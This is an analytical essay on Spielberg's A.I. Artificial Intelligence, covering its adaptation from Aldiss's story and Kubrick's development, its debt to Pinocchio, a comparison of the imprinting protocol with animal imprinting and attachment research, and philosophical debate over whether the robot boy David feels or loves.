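# Irrevocable love in Spielberg's A.I. Artificial Intelligence

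## The film and the story it came from

*A.I. Artificial Intelligence* is a science fiction film that Steven Spielberg wrote and directed, released in June 2001. Its main character, David, is a robot built to look like an eleven-year-old boy and designed to love. When a woman named Monica reads a set of code words aloud to him, he becomes irrevocably attached to her. Neither he, Monica, nor the company that made him can end his love without destroying him. Monica later abandons him in a forest, and most of the film follows his attempt to get back to her. The director Stanley Kubrick had worked on the project on and off from 1982 until he died in 1999, starting from Brian Aldiss's short story *Supertoys Last All Summer Long* (1969).

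People in the film call humans "orga", for organic, and robots "mecha", for mechanical. Most of them treat mecha as property. Whether they are right to do so depends on whether David is a moral patient, the philosophers' term for a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. It also matters whether he has a welfare, meaning that his life can go well or badly for him.

### The plot

The captions in the University of Auckland's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* reproduce the film's opening narration, which describes a world after the icecaps have melted. The sea has flooded Amsterdam, Venice and New York. Hundreds of millions of people have starved in poorer countries, while most governments in the developed world now license pregnancies. Robots have become essential to the economy because they don't eat and use no resources beyond those needed to build them.

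At Cybertronics, a robot maker in New Jersey, Professor Hobby proposes a new product to the staff: a robot child whose love for the parent it imprints on will never end. He expects demand from couples who cannot get a licence to have a child. A colleague asks what responsibility such a parent would have toward the robot in return. Hobby replies that God created Adam to love Him.

Henry Swinton works for Cybertronics. His son Martin has an incurable illness and has been in suspended animation for five years, and a doctor worries about Henry's wife Monica, who can neither mourn the boy nor have him back. The company picks Henry to test its prototype, and he brings David home. Monica is furious. She tells Henry that there is no substitute for your own child, and he promises to return the robot in the morning but doesn't. David silently follows her around the house, laughs too loudly at dinner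 and once walks in on her in the bathroom. Slowly she softens, and one day she sits him down and reads out the code, after which he calls her Mommy instead of Monica. Before long he asks her whether she will die, and she tells him that she will live for ages, for fifty years. He asks Teddy, a robot bear that used to belong to Martin, whether fifty years is a long time, and Teddy says he doesn't think so.

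Martin recovers and comes home. He treats David as a toy and a rival, gets Monica to read *Pinocchio* to the two of them, and provokes David at the table until David stuffs himself with spinach and malfunctions. He also promises to help David win Monica's love if David cuts off a lock of her hair while she sleeps. David tries, but the point of the scissors pokes Monica in the eye. Henry wants David gone, but Monica refuses to send him back because Cybertronics destroys any imprinted child that a family returns.

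At Martin's poolside birthday party, other boys explain orga and mecha to David and try a knife on him to see whether he has a pain alarm, which he does. David clutches Martin, begging to be kept safe, and they both fall into the water, where Martin nearly drowns.

Monica takes David for a drive in the country. She is supposed to be returning him to the factory, but she stops in a forest, gives him some money, warns him to stay away from people, and leaves him there with Teddy. He asks if he can come home once he becomes a real boy, as Pinocchio did, and she tells him that stories are not real.

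David decides to find the Blue Fairy, who made Pinocchio real. Hunters catch him and take him to a Flesh Fair, a travelling show where people destroy mecha in front of a cheering crowd. When he pleads for his life, someone in the audience objects that mecha don't do that, and the crowd turns on the showman. David escapes with Gigolo Joe, a robot prostitute on the run after a killer framed him for murder. Joe takes him to Rouge City, a pleasure town across the Delaware, to consult a paid answer service called Dr Know. It directs them to the end of the world "where the lions weep", which turns out to be Manhattan. Before they leave, Joe tells David that Monica loves what he does for her but cannot love him.

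In the drowned city David meets another David, reading in a chair, and smashes it to pieces, shouting that he is the only one. Hobby, whose team supplied the directions, then appears. The team had been waiting to see where David's desire would take him without instructions. Hobby explains that he had a son who was one of a kind, and that David is the first of a kind. Left alone, David finds rows of copies of himself ready for shipping and lets himself fall from the building into the sea.

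Joe fishes David out with a stolen amphibious aircraft, just before the police seize Joe. David has seen something on the sea floor, so he takes the craft down with Teddy and finds the Blue Fairy, a statue in a sunken Coney Island amusement park. A Ferris wheel topples and traps them in front of the statue. David asks it again and again to make him a real boy, until the ocean freezes and he stops moving, and two thousand years pass.

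Humans have died out by then. Bangor University's *AI at 25* (2026) describes the beings who dig David out of the ice as robots of the future. They rebuild the Swintons' house from his memories and tell him, through a figure of the Blue Fairy, that they cannot make him a real boy. They can revive a dead person from a bone or a fingernail, but only for a day. The person dies on first falling asleep and cannot be revived again. Teddy has kept the lock of Monica's hair, so David gets one day with her, without Henry or Martin. The two of them bake him a birthday cake. At dusk she tells him that she has always loved him and falls asleep. David, who has never slept, goes to sleep beside her.

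### Aldiss's story

Most of this is missing from the story, which is about two thousand words long. Monica Swinton lives in an expensive city block behind a projected garden where it is always summer. Three-quarters of the overcrowded world outside is starving. She is lonely and has tried without success to love David, who seems to be three years old. David hides from her. He sits in the nursery starting letters to her that he can't finish, and asks Teddy how to tell real things from things that aren't. Across town, Henry, who in the story is the managing director of a company called Synthank, launches a synthetic serving-man with a speech about abolishing loneliness.

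Monica finds the letters and bursts into tears. When Henry gets home, she tells him that they have won the week's parenthood lottery and may conceive a child. Aldiss does not reveal that David is artificial until the couple discuss what to do about him and the bear. David's speech is still faulty, and he may have to go back to the factory. Meanwhile, David picks a rose because its softness reminds him of his mother.

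Aldiss's story has no imprinting. Nobody reads David a code or decides that he will love Monica in particular, and Aldiss never suggests that the love is permanent or explains where it comes from. David's feelings are not entirely affectionate either, since he writes in one of his unfinished letters that he hates Teddy. The film keeps the family, the bear, the rationing of births and the boy who doubts his mother's love, but it adds Monica's deliberate act of imprinting, on which the rest of its plot depends.

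### From Kubrick to Spielberg

Accounts differ on when Kubrick bought the story. Aldiss (1999), who had the contract to hand when he wrote *A script odyssey*, dates the offer to August 1982 and his own signature to that November. John Baxter's biography of Kubrick, as excerpted in *Stanley Kubrick, Brian Aldiss and A.I.*, puts the purchase around 1977, after *Star Wars* and before Kubrick turned to *The Shining*. The 1982 date is much better supported. Baxter's chronology is also inconsistent, since he describes a quarrel during preparations for *The Shining*, a film of 1980, and then five years of silence that end in 1990. The mix-up probably goes back to the two men's early lunches. They met in 1976, the year the correspondence in the Bodleian Libraries' *Super-Toys Last All Summer Long (filmed as A.I.)* file begins, and talked about *Star Wars* before there was any contract.

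Kubrick had *Pinocchio* in mind early and gave Aldiss an illustrated copy when they started work. Aldiss spent years resisting it, arguing for a modern myth instead of a fairy tale, but Kubrick kept returning to the Blue Fairy. He also kept returning to the idea of throwing David out. Aldiss recalled, in Baxter's account, that Kubrick wanted the boy rejected and sent to "Tin City", a skid row where old robots worked until they died. Kubrick later dismissed that material. Tim Aldiss, in *Brian Aldiss, Supertoys, and the Long Shadow of Kubrick's A.I.*, a summary of a lecture by the Kubrick scholar Filippo Ulivieri, credits his father's 1990 treatment with two elements that lasted, Monica's biological son and the drowned New York.

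After working briefly and unhappily with the novelist Bob Shaw, Kubrick turned to another British science fiction writer, Ian Watson. In *Plumbing Stanley Kubrick* (2000), Watson recounts that Kubrick hired him in March 1990 to write a 12,000-word story for $20,000, discarded the story within minutes of their next meeting, and then employed him by the week until January 1991. Kubrick wanted a "picaresque robot version of Pinocchio". David and Teddy were too naive to manage a journey alone, so Kubrick asked for a GI Joe figure to help them, and Watson suggested a gigolo instead. According to Ulivieri, Kubrick rejected most of what Watson produced but kept Gigolo Joe, the extinction of humanity and Monica's return for one day. Watson finished with a ninety-page version of the whole story, which Kubrick lost more than once.

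Sara Maitland, a writer of dark retellings of fairy tales, worked on the project from 1994 into the second half of 1995. With her, Kubrick always called it "Pinocchio". In *Kubrick, A.I., and the Problem of Pinocchio*, Graham Allen (2021) went through the treatments from the Watson and Maitland years and found two stories that Kubrick never managed to reconcile, one in which humanity evolves into machines and another in which a machine-boy becomes human.

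By the mid-1990s Kubrick was proposing that Spielberg direct. Jonathan Rosenbaum (2024), in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this to Spielberg's ability to film a child actor quickly, before the child visibly aged, and to handle certain kinds of emotion. Kubrick then put the project aside for *Eyes Wide Shut*, and after his death his family and longtime collaborators asked Spielberg to take it on. Matt Melia, in *The Post-Kubrickian*, examined an 89-page treatment from Kubrick's work with Watson that Spielberg had annotated and returned in 1996. Melia found that the film follows the treatment fairly closely, though Spielberg softened it in places. In the treatment Monica tells David that he can come home when he is real, a false promise that Spielberg removed. The producer Bonnie Curtis, in The Ringer's *From Kubrick to Spielberg* (2021), described Spielberg as trying to direct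 a Kubrick film.

Watson explains where Joe came from but doesn't mention the imprinting or say who made David's love irreversible. His silence is weak evidence, because he doesn't reliably remember his own contributions. When he saw the film, he assumed that Spielberg had invented the Flesh Fair. Years later a researcher told him that he had written several versions of it himself, and he found them among his own printouts. The treatment is better evidence. In it Hobby already says that love will be the key to robots acquiring a kind of subconscious, which is nearly the speech he gives in the film. A robot designed around love therefore predates Spielberg's screenplay, but this doesn't show that the love was already irreversible. That idea could have come from Kubrick, one of his writers or Spielberg.

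### What the film takes from *Pinocchio*

Carlo Collodi's *Pinocchio* is a nineteenth-century Italian children's book about a wooden puppet who runs away from his maker, lies, skips school and falls in with swindlers. Over many chapters he learns to work and to care for the old man who carved him, and a fairy turns him into a boy. The film borrows the artificial child, the fairy, the long journey in bad company and the threat of being burned. In one of the two passages Monica reads aloud, a showman calls for Pinocchio as firewood to finish roasting a sheep. When the Flesh Fair's showman puts David on stage, David screams that he is not Pinocchio and begs not to be burned. If Melia is right, Teddy owes more to Disney's cartoon than to Collodi, since Spielberg asks in his notes on the treatment for the bear to be more of an active conscience, like Jiminy Cricket.

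The film reverses the puppet's education. The other passage Monica reads describes Pinocchio's transformation into a real boy. He works until midnight and makes sixteen baskets where he used to make eight, and the fairy forgives his past misdeeds in return for his good heart. He starts out wayward and learns devotion, and becoming real is his reward. David is devoted from the moment Monica finishes the code, so he doesn't need to learn this from the book. Instead, he comes to believe that if he becomes real, he will be loved. In the forest he apologises for everything he can think of, including breaking himself, and promises Monica to be "so real" for her. No improvement he could make would change her mind, and when the Blue Fairy finally answers him, she can't grant his wish.

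The Nation's *Virtual Pinocchio* objected that joining the two stories misses the point of Aldiss's, because Pinocchio wants to earn the right to be real. It describes the difference fairly. Aldiss's David wonders whether he is real, but he doesn't know there might be anything to earn, and he doesn't go on a quest. The quest came from Collodi's plot, and the film had to change a basic part of that too, since Monica drives off and leaves David, while Pinocchio chooses to run away from his father.

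## The imprinting protocol and imprinting in animals

### The terms and the words

Soon after David arrives, Henry tells Monica what keeping him would involve. In the captions at the University of Auckland, he calls the procedure an imprinting protocol. Monica would have to speak seven printed words to David in the right order. Henry explains that the imprinting is irreversible. It would seal David's love, "in a sense, hard-wired", and Henry and Monica would be part of him forever. For that reason, owners may not resell an imprinted child. If they decide not to keep it, they must return it to Cybertronics, which will destroy it. Henry had to sign a letter of agreement before the company would let Monica see David, and now she has to sign it too. He asks her not to imprint until she is entirely sure. She calls him a silly man and says that of course she isn't sure.

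Monica goes ahead anyway. David asks whether it is a game. She tells him she is going to read some words that won't make sense, and asks him to keep looking at her. With her hand on the back of his neck, she asks whether he can feel it and whether any of this hurts. Then she reads seven words and three names: cirrus, Socrates, particle, decibel, hurricane, dolphin, tulip, Monica, David, Monica. She is still wondering aloud whether she did it right when David asks what the words were for, and calls her Mommy instead of Monica. She never answers his question, but asks him who she is, and he tells her that she is his mommy.

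Henry mentions only the seven words, so it isn't clear whether the touch and the names are part of the mechanism. The names probably are, because something has to identify the person David will love. The seven words are unrelated and would hardly ever come up together in conversation, so they make a good password, but they don't identify anyone. Hobby proposed a child that would love "the parent or parents it imprints on", and Henry talks as if David would be bound to both him and Monica, but only Monica reads the words, and she gives only her own name. David goes on calling Henry by his first name.

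Both adults have to sign something. David agrees only to listen to words that Monica has described as nonsense, and nobody tells him beforehand how the words will affect him.

In *A.I.: Artificial Intelligence as Philosophy*, the computer scientist Gamez points out that the ban on resale also suits the manufacturer, because it prevents a second-hand market. He expects many owners to do as Monica does and abandon their robots rather than send them to be destroyed. He also suggests that if David merely simulated love, there would be no need to send him back for disposal. This seems wrong, because a robot that only behaved as if it loved Monica, permanently and exclusively, would be just as useless to a second family.

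### Five properties of David's bond

David's love has five properties, which are established by Hobby's sales pitch, Henry's conditions and the plot. An engineer could have left out any one of them and kept the other four, but they are easy to mistake for a single property because David has them all.

| Property | What it means for David | A robot child with the other four properties but not this one |
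|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Nobody can remove the bond without destroying him | Cybertronics has a cancelling code but never uses it |
| Fixed on named persons | He loves Monica in particular, and nobody can take her place | He loves whoever owns him at the time |
| Unconditional | His love doesn't depend on how she treats him | He turns cold when she is harsh and warms again when she is kind, though the bond itself stays |
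| Unending | His love lasts as long as he does | The bond lapses by itself after fifty years, and until then nobody can remove it |
| Undeveloping | His love stays a small child's love for his mother | He loves her forever, but grows up and comes to love her as an adult son |

Henry's conditions establish the first property, and the three names establish the second. Hobby promises love that will never end and a perfect child "caught in a freeze-frame, always loving, never ill, never changing". David keeps loving Monica after she drives away from him, which suggests that his love is unconditional, though no one says so outright.

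A bond is irreversible if nobody can undo it, and unending if it never stops. A bond can have either property without the other. For example, people may be unable to cancel a bond that has a timer in it, but it will still run out, and a bond with an off switch can last forever if nobody presses it.

Irreversible love is harder to separate from unconditional love. If Monica could permanently end David's love by being cruel enough, it would not be irreversible. For his love to be irreversible but conditional, his affection would have to come and go with her behaviour while the underlying bond survived.

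David does develop in other ways. He makes plans, becomes jealous and sets out on a journey that nobody programmed, which delights Hobby. But what he wants from Monica doesn't change. He tells Joe that once he is real, she will read to him, tuck him in, sing to him and tell him a hundred times a day that she loves him. He still wants this two thousand years later. When he hopes that the revived Monica might be an exception and live past the first day, one of the future robots remarks that his makers created him to be very young.

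The properties also explain different parts of the plot. The rule that unwanted children go back for destruction follows from the first two. If David could love each new owner in turn, or if the company could erase his bond, he could go to another family. His vigil in front of the statue depends on his love being unending. If it had expired after fifty years, he would have stopped asking for Monica long before the future robots found him.

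### Lorenz's account

The word "imprinting" comes from the study of birds. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz described the process in a German paper in 1935, and then for English readers in *The Companion in the Bird's World* (1937). He had noticed that in some species a newly hatched bird has no inborn picture of its parent. Greylag goslings would follow a human keeper, while newly hatched curlews would not. A gosling learns what a parent looks like from whatever it meets first, and then follows that person, bird or object.

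Lorenz thought that imprinting differed from ordinary learning. According to *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991), he and others held that it needs no reward such as food, can happen only during a short period early in life, and cannot be reversed. Lorenz also thought that it determines which kind of animal a bird will court as an adult.

Compared with imprinted birds, David is unusual in directing everything he does at one woman. In Lorenz's theory, as Gallagher (1973) summarises it in *Sexual Imprinting*, a bird becomes attached to a class of objects rather than to one member of the class, so a gosling raised by Lorenz would be imprinted on human beings in general. A bird can also direct different behaviours at different classes. Lorenz described a jackdaw that was imprinted on humans for most purposes but flew with hooded crows and fed and cared for young jackdaws.

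Later experimenters worked in the laboratory, mostly with domestic chicks and mallard ducklings. They typically hatch the birds in darkness and, at about a day old, show them a conspicuous object, often a rotating box or a coloured ball, usually for an hour or two. They then offer each bird a choice between the familiar object and a new one. A chick near its object snuggles up to it and twitters softly. When the experimenter takes the object away, the chick grows restless and calls shrilly. This is attachment in the ordinary sense, since the bird seeks closeness to a particular thing and becomes distressed without it. The object need not be alive or do anything for the chick.

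### The sensitive period

Lorenz's short period, now usually called the sensitive period, is less rigid than he thought. Eckhard Hess reported that ducklings' positive responses to an object rose until about fifteen hours after hatching and had almost vanished by thirty hours. But Bolhuis reports that Smith and Nott got domestic chicks to start following an object that combined sight and sound as late as ten days after hatching.

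Bateson (2017), in *Imprinting and Attachment*, argues that maturation helps to start the sensitive period for imprinting but that experience ends it, so its timing is not fixed. The young bird gets to know its surroundings, which may be its mother, other chicks or the walls of its cage. Once it can tell these from unfamiliar things, it starts to avoid the unfamiliar things, so it has little chance to become attached to them. Its brain may still be able to learn about them. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, likewise concludes that imprinting itself can end the sensitive period, and that the ability to learn may outlast that period.

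David's case looks rather similar. Henry gives Monica no deadline, so David can apparently wait unimprinted for as long as she likes, and the imprinting itself settles whom he will love. But a bird's period for imprinting ends because the bird shies away from strangers, and experimenters found that they could gradually overcome that shyness.

### Experiments on reversal

Jaynes noticed in the 1950s that calling imprinting irreversible could mean either that a bird, once attached, will never direct its social behaviour to anything new or, more modestly, that it may do so but won't forget the first object.

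Salzen and Meyer tested the stronger claim in the 1960s. They hung a coloured ball, either blue or green, in each chick's cage for three days, and the chicks came to prefer it to a ball of the other colour. Then they swapped the balls, and after another three days the chicks preferred the second ball, although the researchers had done nothing to make them forget the first except replace it.

Cherfas and Scott repeated the experiment in 1981 and found the same reversal. They then kept the chicks in isolation for three days, and the preference for the first ball came back. The chicks might have forgotten both balls and merely liked one colour better, so Bolhuis and Bateson ran another version in 1990, with three days of one object, three days of another, and then three days of both together. When the objects differed only in colour, the chicks shifted back towards the first one but ended up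 with no clear preference. When the objects also differed in shape and pattern, the chicks returned to the first one, and McCabe notes that this happened whichever object had come first.

Bateson's explanation separates recognising an object from acting on it. In his model, a chick has plenty of room to store what objects look like, but only limited access to the system that controls its behaviour. The first object takes up that access. The links between the memory of that object and the control system weaken when the object is absent, so a second object can take over, but the memory of the first remains and its links can form again.

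The first object also matters. Boakes and Panter gave some chicks a live hen for two days and others a toy windmill, then gave both groups a moving cup for three days. The windmill chicks became attached to the cup, while the hen chicks did not. Bolhuis suggests that chicks have an inborn tendency to approach anything with a head and neck, which gives a hen an advantage over a cup. This is a better explanation than irreversible attachment to natural mothers. If so, one hen should be able to replace another, and Kent found in 1987 that it could. After three days with a live hen, chicks preferred her to a stranger, but after three days with a second hen, they preferred the second. They lost their preference for a familiar hen after only four hours away from her.

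Testing Lorenz's claim about courtship required longer experiments. Gallagher describes a series that Guiton ran on Brown Leghorn cockerels. In the first, published in 1961, newly hatched chicks followed either a triangular or a rectangular box, spent their first week in isolation and then lived together. As adults, they preferred the box they had followed to the other box as a sexual partner. But when Guiton offered a choice between the box and a stuffed hen, all of them responded to the hen and only two also responded to the box.

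For his next experiment Guiton kept the birds isolated until he tested them, at about three months. These birds did prefer the box to the stuffed hen, and four days of living with other birds didn't change that. At eight months they were still sexually responsive to humans. When Guiton isolated each one for a day and then walked into its pen, the cocks courted him. Then he let in live hens, and every cock immediately turned to them.

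In 1966 Guiton reported on cockerels that he had raised for 47 days out of sight of other fowl, handling them with yellow gloves and giving them a hormone to bring on sexual behaviour. Ten of eleven isolated birds responded sexually to a yellow glove, and four responded to a stuffed young hen. All six birds raised in a group responded to the hen, and one also responded to the glove. He then put the birds in a communal pen for three days and tested a larger number. Twelve of seventeen isolated birds now responded to the hen, but fifteen still responded to the glove. Gallagher doubts that these experiments prove a reversal, because Guiton never made the birds choose between the glove and a live hen.

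The best evidence for Lorenz's view came from zebra finches. Immelmann had Bengalese finches, a related species, raise young male zebra finches, and as adults the males preferred Bengalese females. They still did after he confined them with females of their own species until they had raised young together. In 1991, Kruijt and Meeuwissen found that males did switch to their own species if they went straight into three months of breeding with a zebra finch female, but kept their preference for the foster species if they had first taken part in a series of courtship tests. Early courtship seems able to consolidate a preference that was still open to change. Immelmann had also tested his males before they bred, which may be why they didn't switch.

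The strong claim is therefore false, both for young birds' attachments to a parent and for adults' choice of mate. The weaker claim, that a first attachment leaves a memory and has some tendency to return, is fairly well supported.

Gamez, who compares David directly with Lorenz's geese, says that an injection of the hormone oxytocin can reopen the imprinting window in sheep. The well-known experiments, by Keith Kendrick and Barry Keverne, concern ewes, not lambs. A ewe learns the smell of her newborn within a few hours of giving birth and then drives other lambs away. The experimenters took ewes that had not just given birth, prepared them with other hormones, and infused oxytocin into their brains, and the ewes began to mother lambs. The treatment produced a mother's attachment to her young, which Cybertronics has no code for. At Hobby's presentation, a colleague asks whether the real difficulty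 won't be getting a human to love the robot back.

### How David compares with a gosling

Like a gosling, David needs no reward to become attached, and whom he attaches to is a matter of chance. A gosling will take Lorenz for its parent if he is there at the right time, and David would have loved any other customer who read him the code. Both search for the missing parent and are distressed when they can't find her.

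Imprinting in animals differs from David's more than the shared word suggests. Bateson complains that "imprinting" calls up the image of a single stamp, when the real process takes time. A chick has to learn what its mother looks like from the front, the side and the back, and it actively looks for new views of her. McCabe describes an experiment in which chicks saw a red or a yellow stimulus and could then press a pedal to see either colour. After fifteen minutes with one colour, they worked to see the other, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. David's bond involves no such learning and is complete once Monica has spoken ten words.

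A bird can also form a second attachment. If David were a chick, a few days with another mother might be enough for him to attach to her, although his feelings for Monica might well come back later. A gosling's attachment also benefits the gosling by keeping it near an adult that will protect it until it can manage alone. David's attachment is a designed desire, one that a maker gave him on purpose, in his case to benefit the people who buy him. It leads him away from safety, and when the future robots offer him a home, all he wants from them is Monica.

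The gosling clearly has none of the five properties in the form David has them. Its bond can change, can fade when the parent is absent, and loosens as the bird grows up. In Lorenz's theory the bond isn't directed at one individual, although Kent's chicks could tell one hen from another. The best evidence on whether such a bond is unconditional comes from mammals.

### Attachment to a caregiver who hurts

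In the late 1950s the American psychologist Harry Harlow separated infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave them two dummies, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. The infants spent most of their time clinging to the cloth dummy, even when the milk came from the wire one. This undermined the theory that infants love their mothers because their mothers feed them.

Harlow and his student Leonard Rosenblum then rigged the cloth dummy to blast infants with compressed air at intervals. These infants spent more time on it than other infants spent on a harmless dummy. Harlow saw the same persistence with live mothers. Some females he had raised without mothers became violent or indifferent parents, and their infants kept climbing back after being pushed away or bitten.

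A frightened infant monkey runs to its mother. Here the dummy mother was also what frightened the monkeys, so each blast of air gave them another reason to cling to it. They clung because they were afraid, not because they had considered how the dummy treated them and forgiven it.

The neuroscientist Regina Sullivan and colleagues found something similar in rats and showed more clearly when it stops. They gave young pups a mild electric shock together with an unfamiliar smell. Pups about eight days old learned to approach the smell, although the shock plainly hurt them. Pups a few days older learned to avoid it, as adult rats do. In later work, the team found that pups of this older age also became attracted to the smell if their mother was present during the shocks.

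Very young pups are nearly helpless and find their mother by smell. A pup that learned to avoid her because she had trodden on it would starve, so it makes sense that pups learn attraction first and avoidance only when they are nearly ready to leave the nest. The experiment used a smell, which is much simpler than a mother, and it shows how an attraction starts but not how long it lasts. Still, the pup's attraction withstands pain, as David's does, though the pup lacks some of his other properties, since its way of learning attachments changes within days.

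Monica leaves David in the forest to save him from the factory, and she isn't cruel in the way that Harlow's dummies were. But the experiments on monkeys and rats suggest that a young creature in his position would cling harder, and he does. His pleading can therefore be explained without the imprinting protocol.

### Bowlby on children

John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist, applied the animal work to children. In *Attachment and Loss*, whose first volume appeared in 1969, he argued that a baby's tie to its mother is a system of its own, which evolved because it kept infants close to someone who would protect them. The baby doesn't choose whether to form this tie or with whom. Like a chick, it starts with some preferences. Bateson mentions that a day-old baby already prefers its mother's voice to other women's, having heard it before birth, and that babies are drawn to anything resembling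 a face.

A human baby takes months to become attached to one person. For the first few weeks it will accept comfort from almost anyone. It gradually responds more to the people who look after it, but it usually shows a definite attachment only in the second half of its first year, when it follows one person about and protests when she leaves. By then she has answered its cries, and played and talked with it, thousands of times. Bateson cites an experiment by Murray and Trevarthen in which two-month-old babies saw their mothers on a television screen. The babies behaved normally until the experimenters delayed the mother's responses, so that she was no longer answering them. Then they became upset, although they could still see her face.

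Most children also become attached to more than one person. When Schaffer and Emerson followed sixty babies in Glasgow in the early 1960s, most had several attachments by eighteen months, often including the father. Bowlby thought one figure usually comes first, but he didn't dismiss the others. Attachment changes as children grow. From about three, they begin to understand that their mother has plans of her own, and can put up with her absence if they know when she will be back. Adolescents turn to friends and partners for much of what they used to want from their parents.

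David's attachment is unchosen, like a child's. It also survives bad treatment, and in this it resembles a child's attachment more than a bird's. Adults can't simply decide to stop being attached to their mothers, and a kind stepmother doesn't cancel the first bond, so a child's attachment comes fairly close to being irreversible and fixed on a particular person. This doesn't settle whether it is acceptable to build such a bond. However, a child's attachment grows out of what the parent does, while David's is complete before Monica has done much more than put up with him. A child would probably have become attached to Henry as well, or later to Joe, who saves David's life. A child can also grow to need the attachment less.

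Bowlby and his colleague James Robertson studied toddlers whose parents had left them in hospitals and residential nurseries, at a time when visiting was rare. At first the children cried and searched. After some days they grew quiet and withdrawn. If the separation went on long enough, they became interested in other people again, and some hardly seemed to recognise their mothers when they returned. Bowlby thought the bond was still there and the coolness was a defence. In many children the need for the mother came back, often with a good deal of anger. David enters the first stage when he is left in the forest, and he is still in it when the ocean freezes.

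## Whether David's attachment is love

David searches and pleads like a lost toddler, but a machine could do both without feeling anything. If he does feel something, it might be need or fixation rather than love. Resolving the first doubt requires knowing what goes on inside him, while resolving the second requires deciding what love is and looking at how he treats Monica and everyone else.

### Whether he feels anything

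A sceptic can accept everything on the screen and still hold that David is only following his programming. When Monica reads the imprinting words, she starts a program that makes him follow her, call her Mommy and beg. On this view, the audience supplies the love, because people read feelings into almost anything with a face. David wants to be a real boy only in the sense that a navigation system has a destination. He has a goal, works out that becoming real would serve it, and feels nothing when he fails.

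Gary Varner gives a version of this argument in Mind Matters' *AI Artificial Intelligence Part 10* (2026), using the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a manual that tells him which symbols to send out in reply to the symbols that come in. His replies are correct, but he doesn't understand them. Varner thinks David likewise hugs Monica without knowing what a hug means. At most, the thought experiment shows that following rules isn't enough for understanding. It doesn't show that David only follows rules, and Searle himself thought that brains were machines that could think.

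Spielberg also hints that robots feel more than their makers suppose. At the start of the film, Hobby stabs the hand of Sheila, a current-generation robot, and asks what he did to her feelings. She answers that he hurt her hand. She says love means widening her eyes and breathing a little faster. Hobby takes this as proof that she has no inner life. But Bright Lights Film Journal's *Human, mecha, supermecha and David*, an essay by an academic philosopher, points out that she sheds a tear as he opens up her face. At the Flesh Fair, an old robot asks to have his pain receivers shut off.

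For Gamez, neither this behaviour nor David's intelligence shows whether he is conscious. Gamez counts anything that behaves intelligently as intelligent, whatever it is made of, but he takes consciousness to be a physical property that depends on how a thing is built. He compares a simulated brain to a computer model of rabbits and lynxes. If the model contains 56 rabbits, the computer's memory holds the binary digits 111000, which are not warm or furry and which a lynx cannot eat. A simulated brain might likewise lack the consciousness of a real one. People can judge one another's consciousness from behaviour because they are all built in much the same way, but a robot might say it is conscious because of a single line of code.

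Gamez would measure David's physical states and convert them into a description of his experience, using a mathematical theory developed on human beings. Nobody has such a theory yet, and Gamez admits that one based on natural brains could miss kinds of consciousness that occur only in artificial systems.

Gamez's warning about behaviour is more secure than his view of what consciousness is. Functionalists hold that anything organised in the right way would be conscious, whether made of cells or silicon. Gamez disagrees because he thinks that what a physical system computes depends on how somebody interprets it. If the functionalists are right, David's design is slight evidence that he is conscious, because Hobby based it on the impulse pathways of a neuron. The evidence would be stronger if Hobby had mapped more than one neuron.

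In *Spielberg's AI*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2001) complains that Spielberg hadn't thought about what "robot" and "programmed" mean. If surgeons gradually replaced a sick person's organs with synthetic ones, and the patient otherwise stayed the same, nobody would say that a robot had taken the patient's place, so synthetic parts can't be what matters. Programming can't be either, because a baby's genes give it the capacity to feel without the baby having any say. Harnad then accepts the film's premise that David has feelings. He argues that mistreating David is therefore literally racism, and that the metal inside the robots only keeps the audience from noticing. He would have preferred a film about how anyone can tell whether another being feels, which he regards as the same problem for robots as for people.

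Gamez would deny that doubting David's consciousness is the same problem as doubting other people's, since other people have brains like one's own and David may not. He could also object to the argument from gradually replacing organs. Everyone agrees that a patient with a synthetic heart is still conscious, but there is no such agreement about a patient with a synthetic brain. Gamez's caution seems right for a real robot. David, however, is a character in a story that loses much of its point if he isn't conscious, so Harnad's view suits the film better.

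### Cruelty to something that may not feel

If David feels nothing, nobody can be cruel to him. Monica would just be leaving a machine in a forest, and the Flesh Fair would just be a demolition show. Gamez makes the same point and adds that people could then treat robots like toasters and junk them when they had finished with them. Humans might still be wronged. Cybertronics would have let Monica agonise over a machine that couldn't suffer, and a crowd that learns to enjoy a child's screams may not always check whether the child is a robot.

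Gamez's standard is also stricter than it first appears. He thinks that emotions are perceptions of the body's state and that some of them are unconscious, as when a person is tense for hours before noticing their hunched shoulders. David's fear could therefore make him run and plead without his experiencing it. Gamez holds that only conscious emotions matter to how we should treat someone, so this kind of fear would not make it cruel to frighten David.

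If nobody can tell whether David suffers, people who harm him can still be accused of recklessness. Someone who hears a thing beg for its life and carries on without knowing whether it suffers risks causing terrible suffering. How far people should go to avoid that risk depends partly on what they would have to give up. The Flesh Fair crowd gives up a few minutes' entertainment by sparing David, and it is right to spare him even though his pleading proves nothing. Monica has more to lose. Varner argues in an earlier instalment, Mind Matters' *AI* (2026), that she can't gamble with Martin's safety on the off chance that David is sentient. That is a good reason to get David out of the house, but Monica should still care where he goes.

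Cybertronics has the least excuse, because Hobby set out to build a child that would genuinely love its parents. If he succeeded, the company is selling beings that can be hurt; otherwise, it is selling couples a robot that only imitates love.

### The potion argument

Even if David does feel something for Monica, Varner denies that it could be love, because it came from imprinting. In the first instalment, Mind Matters' *AI*, published in March 2026, he objects that Hobby begins his speech with the word "love" and halfway through slips in "imprint". Varner says imprinting could no more create love than a magic potion could.

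He doesn't explain what is wrong with the potion. Every love has causes that the lover didn't arrange, so an outside cause wouldn't set the drinker's love apart. The hormone oxytocin can make a ewe mother a lamb that isn't hers, and few people would say that human parents love their babies less because hormones are involved. A lack of choice wouldn't set the drinker's love apart either, because nobody chooses to fall in love. A child doesn't pick its mother, and adults often fall for people they would rather not have fallen for.

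Perhaps the problem with a love potion is that it would make the drinker love whoever happened to be there, just as the code would have made David love any other customer. Yet parents usually love a newborn before they know anything about it, and would have loved a different baby just as much.

David's makers gave him his attachment deliberately, for money, which doesn't happen to human babies. Who installed a feeling, and why, seems relevant to whether anyone has wronged him, but much less relevant to what the feeling is. In the medieval romance, Tristan and Isolde drink a love potion by mistake. Their feelings would have been the same if a scheming courtier had given it to them on purpose, and readers have readily called those feelings love.

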